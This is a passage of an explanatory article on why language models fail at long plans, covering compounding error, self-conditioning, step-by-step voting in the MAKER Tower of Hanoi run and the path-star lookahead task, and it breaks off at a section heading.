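# Recovering Plans a Language Model Has Learned but Fails to Execute: Step-by-Step Reasoning, Search and Self-Correction

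## What it means to hold a plan and fail to carry it out

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece. Chatbots and coding assistants write by repeating this operation. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. This is hard to do when writing one piece at a time, because the right first action often depends on what has to happen much later.

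A model can produce a bad plan for two different reasons. Training may never have given it the ability to find a good plan, or it may have learned to predict each step of a good plan but made a mistake while writing the steps out. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, separated these two failures and suggested that a procedure wrapped around the trained model might recover the plan in the second case. They saw no such remedy for the first.

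### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word breaks into several. In the notes for Columbia University's language processing course, *COMS 4705*, "undoubtedly" is a single token, while "beeaaaach" is split into pieces.

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example of a model continuing the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with lower probabilities for "your" and "that". To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. It can always pick the most likely token, or it can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities. Random picking is risky for long outputs because there are so many odd tokens that one turns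 up fairly often, even though each is very unlikely.

Nothing in this procedure rules out planning in principle. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before it:

P(r₁, r₂, r₃) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × P(r₃ | r₁, r₂)

and so on for longer sequences. Every distribution over texts breaks up in this way, including the distribution of texts that a flawless planner would write. A good enough next-token predictor could therefore match that planner exactly. It would need lookahead, meaning that it works out a later step before committing to an earlier one, and the result of that work would already have to show in the probability of the first token. The chain rule guarantees that such a predictor exists. It does not guarantee that training will find it.

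"Next-token prediction" refers to two separate activities, and much of Bachmann and Nagarajan's case depends on distinguishing them. In autoregressive inference, the trained model generates text, conditioning each new token on its own earlier output. In teacher forcing, which is used during training, the model receives the correct earlier tokens at every position, even if it would have written different ones.

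When a model trains on a six-action plan with teacher forcing, it always predicts the fourth action after three correct ones. When it writes a plan alone, it predicts the fourth action from whatever three it has produced. If the second was wrong, the model is continuing a text unlike the ones it trained on, and teacher forcing gave it no practice in recovering. Reinforcement learning can give that practice because it trains the model on text the model itself generated. This method produces most reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

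### The compounding-error argument

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, gave the bluntest version of the case against autoregressive models. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the output outside the set of correct answers. Then an output of L tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^L

With e = 0.01 and L = 200, a model would get the whole output right about 13% of the time (0.99^200). Cutting e to 0.001 raises this to 82%, but the chance still falls as the output gets longer. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of a perfect output halves about every 70 tokens at a 1% error rate and about every 700 at 0.1%. In his slides, LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still calling autoregressive LLMs "doomed" at a New York University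 seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

A more careful version comes from Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, who wanted to explain why the GPT models of that year broke down on long multiplication and logic puzzles. Their version leaves room for recovery. Suppose the work so far is correct with probability s, a correct state goes wrong at the next step with probability e, and a wrong state becomes right again with probability c. After the next step the work is correct with probability

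(1 − e) × s + c × (1 − s)

If c is zero, the probability shrinks by the same factor at every step, which gives LeCun's formula. If c is above zero, the probability settles at c / (c + e) however long the task runs. Dziri and colleagues took c to be far smaller than e, since only a coincidence would turn a wrong intermediate result into the right one. That is reasonable for a model multiplying numbers without checking, but much less so once something can detect the mistake. If e is 0.01 and c is 0.09, for example, the probability levels off at 90%. Dziri and colleagues recommended adding planning modules and refinement methods, so their conclusion is milder than LeCun's, although the mathematics is nearly the same.

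The algebra in (1 − e)^L is sound, but researchers dispute when it describes a real system. Miranda lists three conditions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) challenge the first two in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and that most of the risk of error is at those tokens.

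Concentrating the errors in fewer tokens does not help much by itself. If all the error in the 200-token example falls on 18 tokens, at about 11% each, the chance of a perfect output is 12%, slightly worse than before. Concentration helps only if the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, based on other people's results, but this has not yet been measured on any benchmark. The hypothesis looks doubtful for a plan in which every action can go wrong. The third condition matters more for planning, because it is the one that a procedure outside the model can change.

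### Bachmann and Nagarajan's reply

Bachmann and Nagarajan accept the formula and examine what it assumes. The error rate e is the chance of a wrong token when all the earlier tokens are right. If e is small at every position, the model has learned to predict the next token accurately and will nearly always continue a correct partial plan correctly. On their reading, the argument therefore describes an execution failure, an error in carrying out a plan that the model has learned. It does not rule out recovering the plan with a wrapper, a procedure applied to the trained model at inference time without changing its weights.

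Suppose a checker examines every step, never accepts a wrong one and never rejects a right one, and the model tries again after each rejection. At a 1% error rate, 200 steps then take about 202 attempts on average. If the checker can judge only finished outputs, the model needs about seven and a half complete attempts on average. Either way, a modest amount of extra computation makes up for the decline in accuracy over many steps, but such a checker is hard to get.

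In the other kind of failure, the model's error rate is high in the first place. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can cause this on tasks that need lookahead, and they demonstrate it on a small path-finding task where models guess the first step and copy the rest. High average accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose a 200-token answer has 199 tokens that follow mechanically from the ones before and one that is a blind choice among five routes. Per-token accuracy, measured with the correct earlier tokens supplied, is 99.6%, yet the model finds the right route only one time in five. It fails because of that one choice, without any accumulation of small errors. Judging whether a model holds a plan therefore requires measuring its accuracy on the decisions that matter, rather than its average over all tokens.

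For a model like that, Bachmann and Nagarajan write, "no post-hoc wrapper can salvage a plan out of the model". This holds for recovering a plan that the model has learned, but a wrapper can still produce a correct answer from a model that lacks the plan, and many experiments measure only whether the answer is correct. A program that sampled routes from the guessing model and tested each with a perfect checker would find the right one after five tries on average, but the knowledge of which route was correct would come from the checker. With ten such forks in a row, the same method would need nearly ten million tries.

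### Wrappers and where their gains come from

Bachmann and Nagarajan were referring to four kinds of wrapper. Step-by-step reasoning has the model write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Tree search has the model propose several next steps, then rates the resulting partial plans and expands the promising ones. Checking with backtracking tests the output for errors and returns to an earlier point when it finds one. Self-feedback has the model criticise and then revise its own answer.

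Step-by-step reasoning, search and self-correction can each raise accuracy in three ways. One is elicitation, which means getting the model to show an ability it already has. In this case, the model already predicted the next step correctly whenever the earlier steps were correct, and the method only had to keep an early mistake from making the later steps wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe this case, and researchers can test for it directly by giving the model correct partial plans and checking what it predicts next.

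A wrapper can also add computation. LeCun notes in his slides that an autoregressive model performs a constant number of computational steps between input and output. A chain of thought gets around this limit because each extra token adds another pass through the network, and each pass can use the tokens already written. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite proofs that transformers, the usual design of language models, can compute a wider range of functions when they generate a chain of thought. A search that tries hundreds of branches also adds computation. In both cases, the plan may not exist until the procedure works it out, even if the model had already learned every operation involved.

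A wrapper can also bring in outside information. A program that checks a puzzle solution against the rules does this when it returns "step four is illegal", and even when it returns only "wrong, try again". The natural control is to replace the program with the model's own judgement and measure how much of the gain remains.

Most real wrappers both draw out what the model has already learned and add information from outside it. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study language models paired with a second model trained to score partial outputs. They describe the aim as "eliciting new reasoning capabilities", which doesn't distinguish between drawing out an ability the model already has and giving it a new one. The scorer's training is also a source of information, though a less reliable one than a program that encodes the rules. They warn that seemingly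 harmless errors in the scorer can grow into catastrophic failures as generation proceeds, and that the benefit is far from obvious after accounting for what it takes to train a good scorer. Their method backtracks at random intervals to limit the effect of these errors.

Reasoning models make it even harder to separate what a model does from what a wrapper adds. Step-by-step reasoning began as a wrapper that users requested in the prompt, but reasoning models have learned to do it by default. A wrapper placed around one of these models adds to search and checking that the model may already be doing in its own text.

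### The test problems

Researchers mostly test wrappers on small puzzles whose answers a program can check. The most common is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. The prompt in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) allows four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, or unstack it. The hand can take a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block.

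Suppose C sits on A, B stands alone, and the goal is A on B on C. The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B. Finding this plan takes lookahead, because B has to go on C before A goes on B. Putting A on B first would satisfy part of the goal, but the hand would have to take A off again to move B. An illegal action makes a plan invalid, whereas this detour only adds actions, because every legal move in Blocksworld can be undone.

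Planning researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file defines the types of object and the available actions, and another lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, 2025). Each action has preconditions and effects. In the PDDL code printed in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), unstacking requires that one block is on the other, the upper block is clear and the hand is empty. Afterwards, the hand holds the upper block and the lower one is clear. The validator VAL simulates a plan action by action, checking the preconditions and whether the plan reaches the goal (*Search, Fail, Recover*, 2026). VAL is sound, meaning it never accepts an incorrect plan. PDDL and VAL also handle delivery routes, lifts and many other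 domains.

Results on these problems go out of date quickly. PlanBench, a widely used collection, has Blocksworld tasks with at most five blocks. Corrêa and colleagues tested models on eight domains, including Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of their 360 tasks without tools, while the best conventional planning program solved 234 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Early reports that a model failed at Blocksworld, or succeeded only with a wrapper, are therefore evidence about much weaker models.

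A model's success on a planning task does not show where the plan came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised Blocksworld even after Corrêa and colleagues had replaced every name with a random string, so earlier exposure may have helped. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, found that Gemini 3 Pro could produce the shortest possible plan for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks. The model wrote out its reasoning first, and they saw evidence there that it was simulating an algorithm step by step. This supports added computation as the source of the plan at least as much as it supports a plan stored in advance.

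In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers, using each once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. With 3, 3, 8 and 8, the answer is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). The first step, 8 ÷ 3, gives a fraction and looks unhelpful, so the puzzle is hard for anyone who chooses steps by how promising they seem. Countdown is the same game with a different target each time and often more numbers. Solutions to both games are short and quick to check, so the difficulty lies in finding them.

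In the Tower of Hanoi, the plan is simple but takes many moves to carry out. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. A known procedure always works, but moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. A model that knew the procedure but had a 0.1% error rate per move, and couldn't correct its errors, would move all ten disks without a mistake about 36% of the time.

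## How errors build up over a long plan, and how voting on each step removes them

Execution failures are hard to distinguish from bad plans on ordinary planning tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) therefore gave language models the plan and all the knowledge it required, then measured how long the models could follow the plan without a mistake.

### A task with nothing to plan

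The task is to keep a running sum. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their values, adds them to the running total and reports the result. In one example, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the total after the first turn is 57. The next turn adds "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which takes the total to −39. The sequence of words is the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge needed to carry it out.

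Sinha and colleagues measure accuracy in two ways. Turn accuracy is the share of turns in which the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes up to a given step. The horizon length is the first step at which task accuracy falls below a chosen level, usually 50%.

Their first experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but the task accuracy of even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up values or only added pairs of numbers. Accuracy began to fall when they had to keep a running total, and it fell faster when they also had to look up the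 values.

### How accuracy per step limits the length of a task

If LeCun's formula holds, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes H steps without error with probability p^H. To find how long a task the model can complete with probability s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, the horizon is −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. With p = 0.999 it is about 693. Both figures match the halving lengths that Miranda calculated. Raising per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long. At lower accuracy, improvements extend the horizon much less. Going from 80% to 90% per step raises it only from about three steps to between six and seven. The horizon also depends heavily on how much reliability the user wants. A model with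 p = 0.99 has a 90% chance of a flawless run only up to about ten steps.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that benchmarks made of short questions can hide progress. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on such a benchmark, but it could determine whether a model can finish a long job. The formula is only a rough guide, however, because it assumes that accuracy stays constant. A model with a constant 99% accuracy would have lasted 69 turns on the running sum. None of the models in the first experiment came close, even though most started near 100%.

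### Errors in the model's own history

Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. The growing length of the text might have made the task harder, or the models might have done worse because the text contained their own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers in the same format that had a chosen error rate, from zero upwards, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

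Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Turn accuracy compares each answer with the total before it, so a wrong earlier total does not automatically make the next answer wrong. The further drop came from new mistakes, which the models made because the history contained old ones. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from the same ability that lets a model pick up a task from examples in the prompt, because a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

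This breaks the assumption of a constant, independent error rate, since the chance of an error depends on the length of the text and on earlier errors. The chance of a flawless run depends only on the model's accuracy after a correct history, so length can lower it but self-conditioning can't. Self-conditioning matters only after the first mistake, when it makes a model that might have recovered more likely to err again. This is a reason for a wrapper to remove a mistake from the text before the model continues.

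The effect may also occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks and estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are loose, because an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as never having found a better approach.

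### What made models last longer

Larger models kept a correct total for more turns, and the gains did not shrink as size increased within the range tested. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, so length alone did little harm at that size. Larger size did not prevent self-conditioning, however, since Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model all got worse as the error rate in their history rose.

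Reasoning models did not have this problem. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one of only correct answers. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed at the task rather than to continue the text plausibly. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn without it. The Gemma3 models, which are ordinary models, still showed the effect when asked to reason step by step.

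Prompting the models to check their previous total at every turn, and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary, gave mixed results. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used so many tokens that the models ran out of context sooner and then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check itself.

Shortening the context worked better. Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns, and its accuracy improved as the window got smaller. The running-sum task suits this method unusually well because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns. If a task required an early detail much later, dropping that detail from the window would cause new errors.

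They also tried majority voting, which takes several answers to the same question and keeps the most common one. To compare it fairly with step-by-step reasoning, they drew enough direct answers from Gemma3 12B at each turn to use as many tokens as one chain of thought. Voting improved accuracy only slightly, and the model was much more accurate when it used those tokens to reason.

A final experiment in 2025 put the whole task into a single turn and measured the longest list of words that each model could sum with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's about one per 2,000. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six steps.

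### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The running sum was partly a response to a well-known negative result. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles with adjustable difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to almost zero from about eight disks. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability.

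In one example of such a failure from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model, had to move seven disks, which takes 127 moves. It made 22 correct moves and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is illegal. It continued for another 40 moves and reported at move 63 that every disk had reached the right peg. Every odd-numbered move in the standard solution moves the smallest disk, so move 23 broke a simple pattern the model had followed until then.

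*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the experiment. Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution because the boat was too small for six or more pairs of people, but the test still counted these as failures. On the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes cut their answers short. One wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for firm conclusions.

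The objection about River Crossing is sound, but the one about length explains less. At about ten tokens per move, a ten-disk solution needs roughly 10,000 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000, and Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well before models ran out of room. Models that stopped before they had to account for some of the gap, but not for the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues recorded partway through answers, for example at around move 100 of a ten-disk solution. The correct programs show that the models could state the procedure, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, and writing it is little evidence that a model can follow the procedure for a thousand moves.

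The most informative result came from Shojaee and colleagues themselves, who put the solution algorithm in the prompt and found that the models failed at about the same point as before. If the models had been missing a plan, giving them one should have helped. Shojaee and colleagues read this as a weakness in following logical steps, and Sinha and colleagues read it as a failure of execution. These diagnoses are nearly the same, and part of the dispute is over whether "reasoning" includes reliably carrying out a known procedure.

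Small errors can be enough to cause a sudden collapse in accuracy, as Raju and Netrapalli (2026) show in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 an explicit rule for each Tower of Hanoi move, and labelled the disks randomly so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. Across a range of such repetitive tasks, a constant, independent error rate fitted their results poorly. They propose instead that the network's attention to earlier tokens is slightly wrong, that these small errors add up in proportion to the length of the task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold.

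Their formula has two adjustable quantities, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can point. For a task of length c with q = 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at 100 moves would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. The curve stays high and then drops quickly, so it looks like a breakdown even though only the number of moves has changed. A good fit to the formula shows that a steep drop is weak evidence of missing reasoning, but it does not prove that attention errors are the cause. The formula also failed completely for ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

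Execution failure is therefore the better explanation for the Tower of Hanoi results, but it doesn't explain everything in the original study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet in River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, it typically went wrong after about four. An error rate low enough to allow 100 correct moves can't explain such an early failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training, in which case the models probably hadn't learned the plan.

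Planning also matters more when a model has to work out what to do as it goes. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected over 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude models, in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. As they made the tasks longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, became the dominant causes of failure. A language model assigned most of the causes, and its labels agreed well with human ones on a sample of 40 runs. Because one run could have several causes, the study doesn't show how many failures better execution alone would have prevented.

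### A million moves without an error

If a model knows the procedure but occasionally slips, a wrapper should be able to catch the errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Its system, MAKER, got every move right using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that is not a reasoning model.

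MAKER makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model replies with the next move and the new position. The next call receives that position but none of the earlier text, so neither long text nor a record of old mistakes can reduce accuracy. In tests before the main run, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased.

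For each move, the system collects replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to a single rival answer. This is the worst case, since wrong votes split among several answers are easier to beat. Meyerson and colleagues take the probability that the right answer wins from the classic gambler's ruin problem, but a short argument also gives it.

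Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins and w votes are wrong. It must contain w + k right votes, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. In the new sequence the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first probability is (p / (1 − p))^k times the second, whatever the value of w. Every win for the right answer has a mirror image of this kind, so the overall odds in its favour are p^k to (1 − p)^k. The probability of getting the step right is therefore

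P(step) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

and for N steps with independent errors,

P(all steps) = (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−N)

Without voting, a model with 99% accuracy per step (p = 0.99) has essentially no chance of completing all 1,048,575 steps correctly. The ratio (1 − p) / p is about 0.0101, so requiring a lead of k = 3 votes cuts the chance of a wrong step to about one in 970,000, which gives a 34% chance of a perfect run. With k = 4, the chance of a wrong step falls to about one in 96 million, and the chance of a perfect run rises to 98.9%. The average number of votes per step is close to k / (2p − 1), so raising k from 3 to 4 adds about one call per step, from 3.1 to 4.1.

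At this accuracy, raising k by one makes a wrong step about 99 times rarer, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. This depends on voting after every step. If each call covered many moves, two replies would rarely match completely, and the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate on replies of normal length was on the order of one in a thousand. At that rate, the k = 3 that Meyerson and colleagues used gives a 99.9% chance of success.

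The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so that a second reply is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistake. In two separate runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move went wrong in both. In the full run, however, move 10,241 needed 18 votes because the model repeatedly read one of the stacks from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Wrong replies that made this move gave different resulting positions, which split their votes and let the right answer win.

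MAKER also discards suspect replies before counting votes. It rejects any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The error rate jumped to around 10% in replies longer than about 700 tokens, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. Such replies were rare, so discarding them barely changed average accuracy, but it helped on the few moves where several replies failed together. With more lenient rules, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than independent errors would produce. The format check also requires every disk from 1 to 20 to appear exactly once in the new position. This adds a little outside checking, which catches a reply that has lost a disk but does not test whether the move is legal.

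Meyerson and colleagues supplied the entire plan. Every prompt told the model to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. They also decided that each call should handle one move, and how to write down the position. The model had to read the position, apply the rule and update the position correctly, but it didn't have to look ahead. Meyerson and colleagues mention that models usually propose this strategy when they aren't given one, so the model could probably have supplied the plan, but the experiment did not rely on that. The result shows that a wrapper can remove execution failures almost completely, but not that it can recover a plan.

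In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini do more of the work. The model proposed ways to split a multiplication into simpler parts, voted on the proposals, solved the parts and voted again on how to combine them. The system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. A single call to the same model did much worse on both.

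### When voting settles on the wrong answer

Voting amplifies whichever answer is most common, so more votes make the result worse when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the right answer has a 40% chance on each vote and a single wrong answer has the other 60%, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning with k = 3 and under 2% with k = 10.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where this happens. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces swap sides along a single row, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy and each call handled one move. The reasoning model o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every Tower of Hanoi move with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping it was almost perfect on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces a side it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Voting with a lead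 of three raised its success rate from 14% to 76% with 11 pieces a side and from 0% to 16% with 12. With 13 pieces a side, which takes only 195 moves, it never succeeded.

The model usually chose the right move, and most of its mistakes were in updating the position. When a piece joined a long row of the same colour, o4-mini tended to leave out one of the pieces. Repeating the question produced the same miscount, so extra votes confirmed the error. GPT-5.2 had trouble with different moves, so the difficulty depended partly on the model, and votes from several models might have helped.

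Pushkin and Abbé got past these moves with the same model and no outside checker. If the votes on a move disagree, their method asks the model for the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it. It keeps only the sequences that match the moves already made, then takes a vote among them on the disputed move. This raised o4-mini's success with 13 pieces a side from 0% to 76%, using nearly five times as many tokens. GPT-5.2's results suggest why the method works. On its hardest move with 15 pieces a side, the model was right half the time when it started at that move and every time when it started two moves earlier. The method was therefore drawing out an ability the model already had in this case, but used only from some starting points.

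The same condition helps explain why voting helped so little in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues. Their models voted on each total without writing out any reasoning, and the many votes together used as many tokens as a single chain of thought. Models answering this way mostly failed when a turn contained two words, so the right total was probably not the most common answer. In MAKER, GPT-4.1 mini wrote out its reasoning before each vote, typically for a few hundred tokens, and was right almost every time.

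The votes in the running-sum task also shared a conversation history. If that history contained a mistake or had grown long, it affected every vote in the same turn, so the errors were unlikely to be independent. MAKER gave each voter a short, fresh prompt. Sinha and colleagues got better results by shortening the context, which suggests that a short prompt helps even without voting. No experiment has yet compared the two set-ups directly, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the written reasoning and how much from the fresh prompt. A direct test would be to run the sum with one call per word, a written calculation before each vote, and only the latest total in the prompt.

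## When training never produced the plan

Voting on each step removes errors only if the model usually gets the step right. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task where trained models do no better than chance on the one decision that matters, yet produce everything after it almost perfectly.

### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a start node with d separate arms leading away from it. The model receives all the links between nodes in random order, then the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It has to write out the arm that leads to the goal. This example has three arms:

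```
17 → 42 → 8 → 63
17 → 5 → 71 → 29
17 → 90 → 33 → 56
```

The model is given the links as a shuffled list of pairs (8 63, 17 5, 33 56, 17 90, 71 29, 42 8, 17 42, 5 71, 90 33), followed by the start, 17, and the goal, 29. The correct answer is 17, 5, 71, 29. The numbers are arbitrary labels that change from graph to graph, so memorising routes does not help.

One solution is to follow every arm outwards and keep the one that ends at 29, but it is easier to work backwards from the goal. Only one link ends in 29, and it comes from 71. Only one link ends in 71, and it comes from 5, which is next to the start. Either way, the model has to find the path before it writes the 5, so the task needs lookahead.

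### Why the first node is hard to learn

During training, teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier nodes at every position. The model therefore faces three separate problems in this example:

| Nodes already supplied | Node to predict | How the model can find it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5 | Trace the path back from 29 |
| 17, 5 | 71 | Find the link that starts with 5 |
| 17, 5, 71 | 29 | Find the link that starts with 71, or copy the goal |

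Only the first row takes any planning. Each extra node on an arm adds a row that needs a single lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. More data does not remove the shortcut, because the shortcut works on every graph.

Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the first node still provides a training signal for the backward trace. One wrong lookup in the chain usually leads to the wrong node, so a nearly correct procedure scores no better than a useless one. If the model could try ten different operations at each step, a chain of three steps would have 1,000 possible combinations and a chain of ten would have ten billion, with only one that works in each case. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the time needed to learn the first node grows exponentially with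 the number of steps.

The argument assumes that the model has to find each operation separately, but in the path-star task every step of the trace is the same operation, finding the node before the current one. A learner inclined to reuse one operation would have only ten candidates to try, no matter how long the arm is. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge this exception. Because of it, the argument explains how the difficulty could arise but doesn't establish that the task can't be learned.

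### What the trained models did

For each shape of graph, Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 training examples with labels drawn from 100 numbers, and tested the models on new graphs of the same shape. They trained two models from scratch: a small Transformer and a Mamba model, a recurrent design that compresses what it has read into a running state. They also trained GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019 that had already learned from ordinary text. Its results, in percent of test graphs, were:

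| Arms | Nodes on the path | Normal training | Following a given arm | Path written backwards | All nodes predicted at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

After normal training, accuracy was close to 1/d, the score for choosing one of the d arms at random. The other two models did about the same. With up to ten arms, the models fitted their training graphs perfectly, so they must have memorised the first nodes of those graphs without learning how to find the first node in new graphs. A follow-up study, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), also found chance-level accuracy on graphs of several sizes.

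Bachmann and Nagarajan tested for the shortcut by giving each model a randomly chosen first node and checking whether it wrote out the rest of that arm. The models nearly always did, even when the arm led away from the goal. Given the correct first node, the small Transformer stayed accurate on paths of up to 40 nodes, so compounding error explains almost none of the failure. The graphs with 20 arms are a separate case because the models struggled to fit even the training data.

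When the path is written backwards (29, 71, 5, 17), each node can be found with a single lookup. All three models then learned most shapes almost perfectly, which shows they could do the individual lookups. The last column shows the results when dummy tokens replaced the correct earlier nodes during training, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large learned most shapes this way, and on the graphs with five arms it learned the nodes nearest the goal first. However, the small Transformer learned only the easiest shape, and Mamba learned none.

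In a further test, GPT-2 Large had to predict only the first node, and its accuracy stayed at chance. The first node is therefore hard to learn by itself, and the shortcut does harm by removing information from the rest of the path that could have helped the model learn it.

### What a wrapper adds to blind guessing

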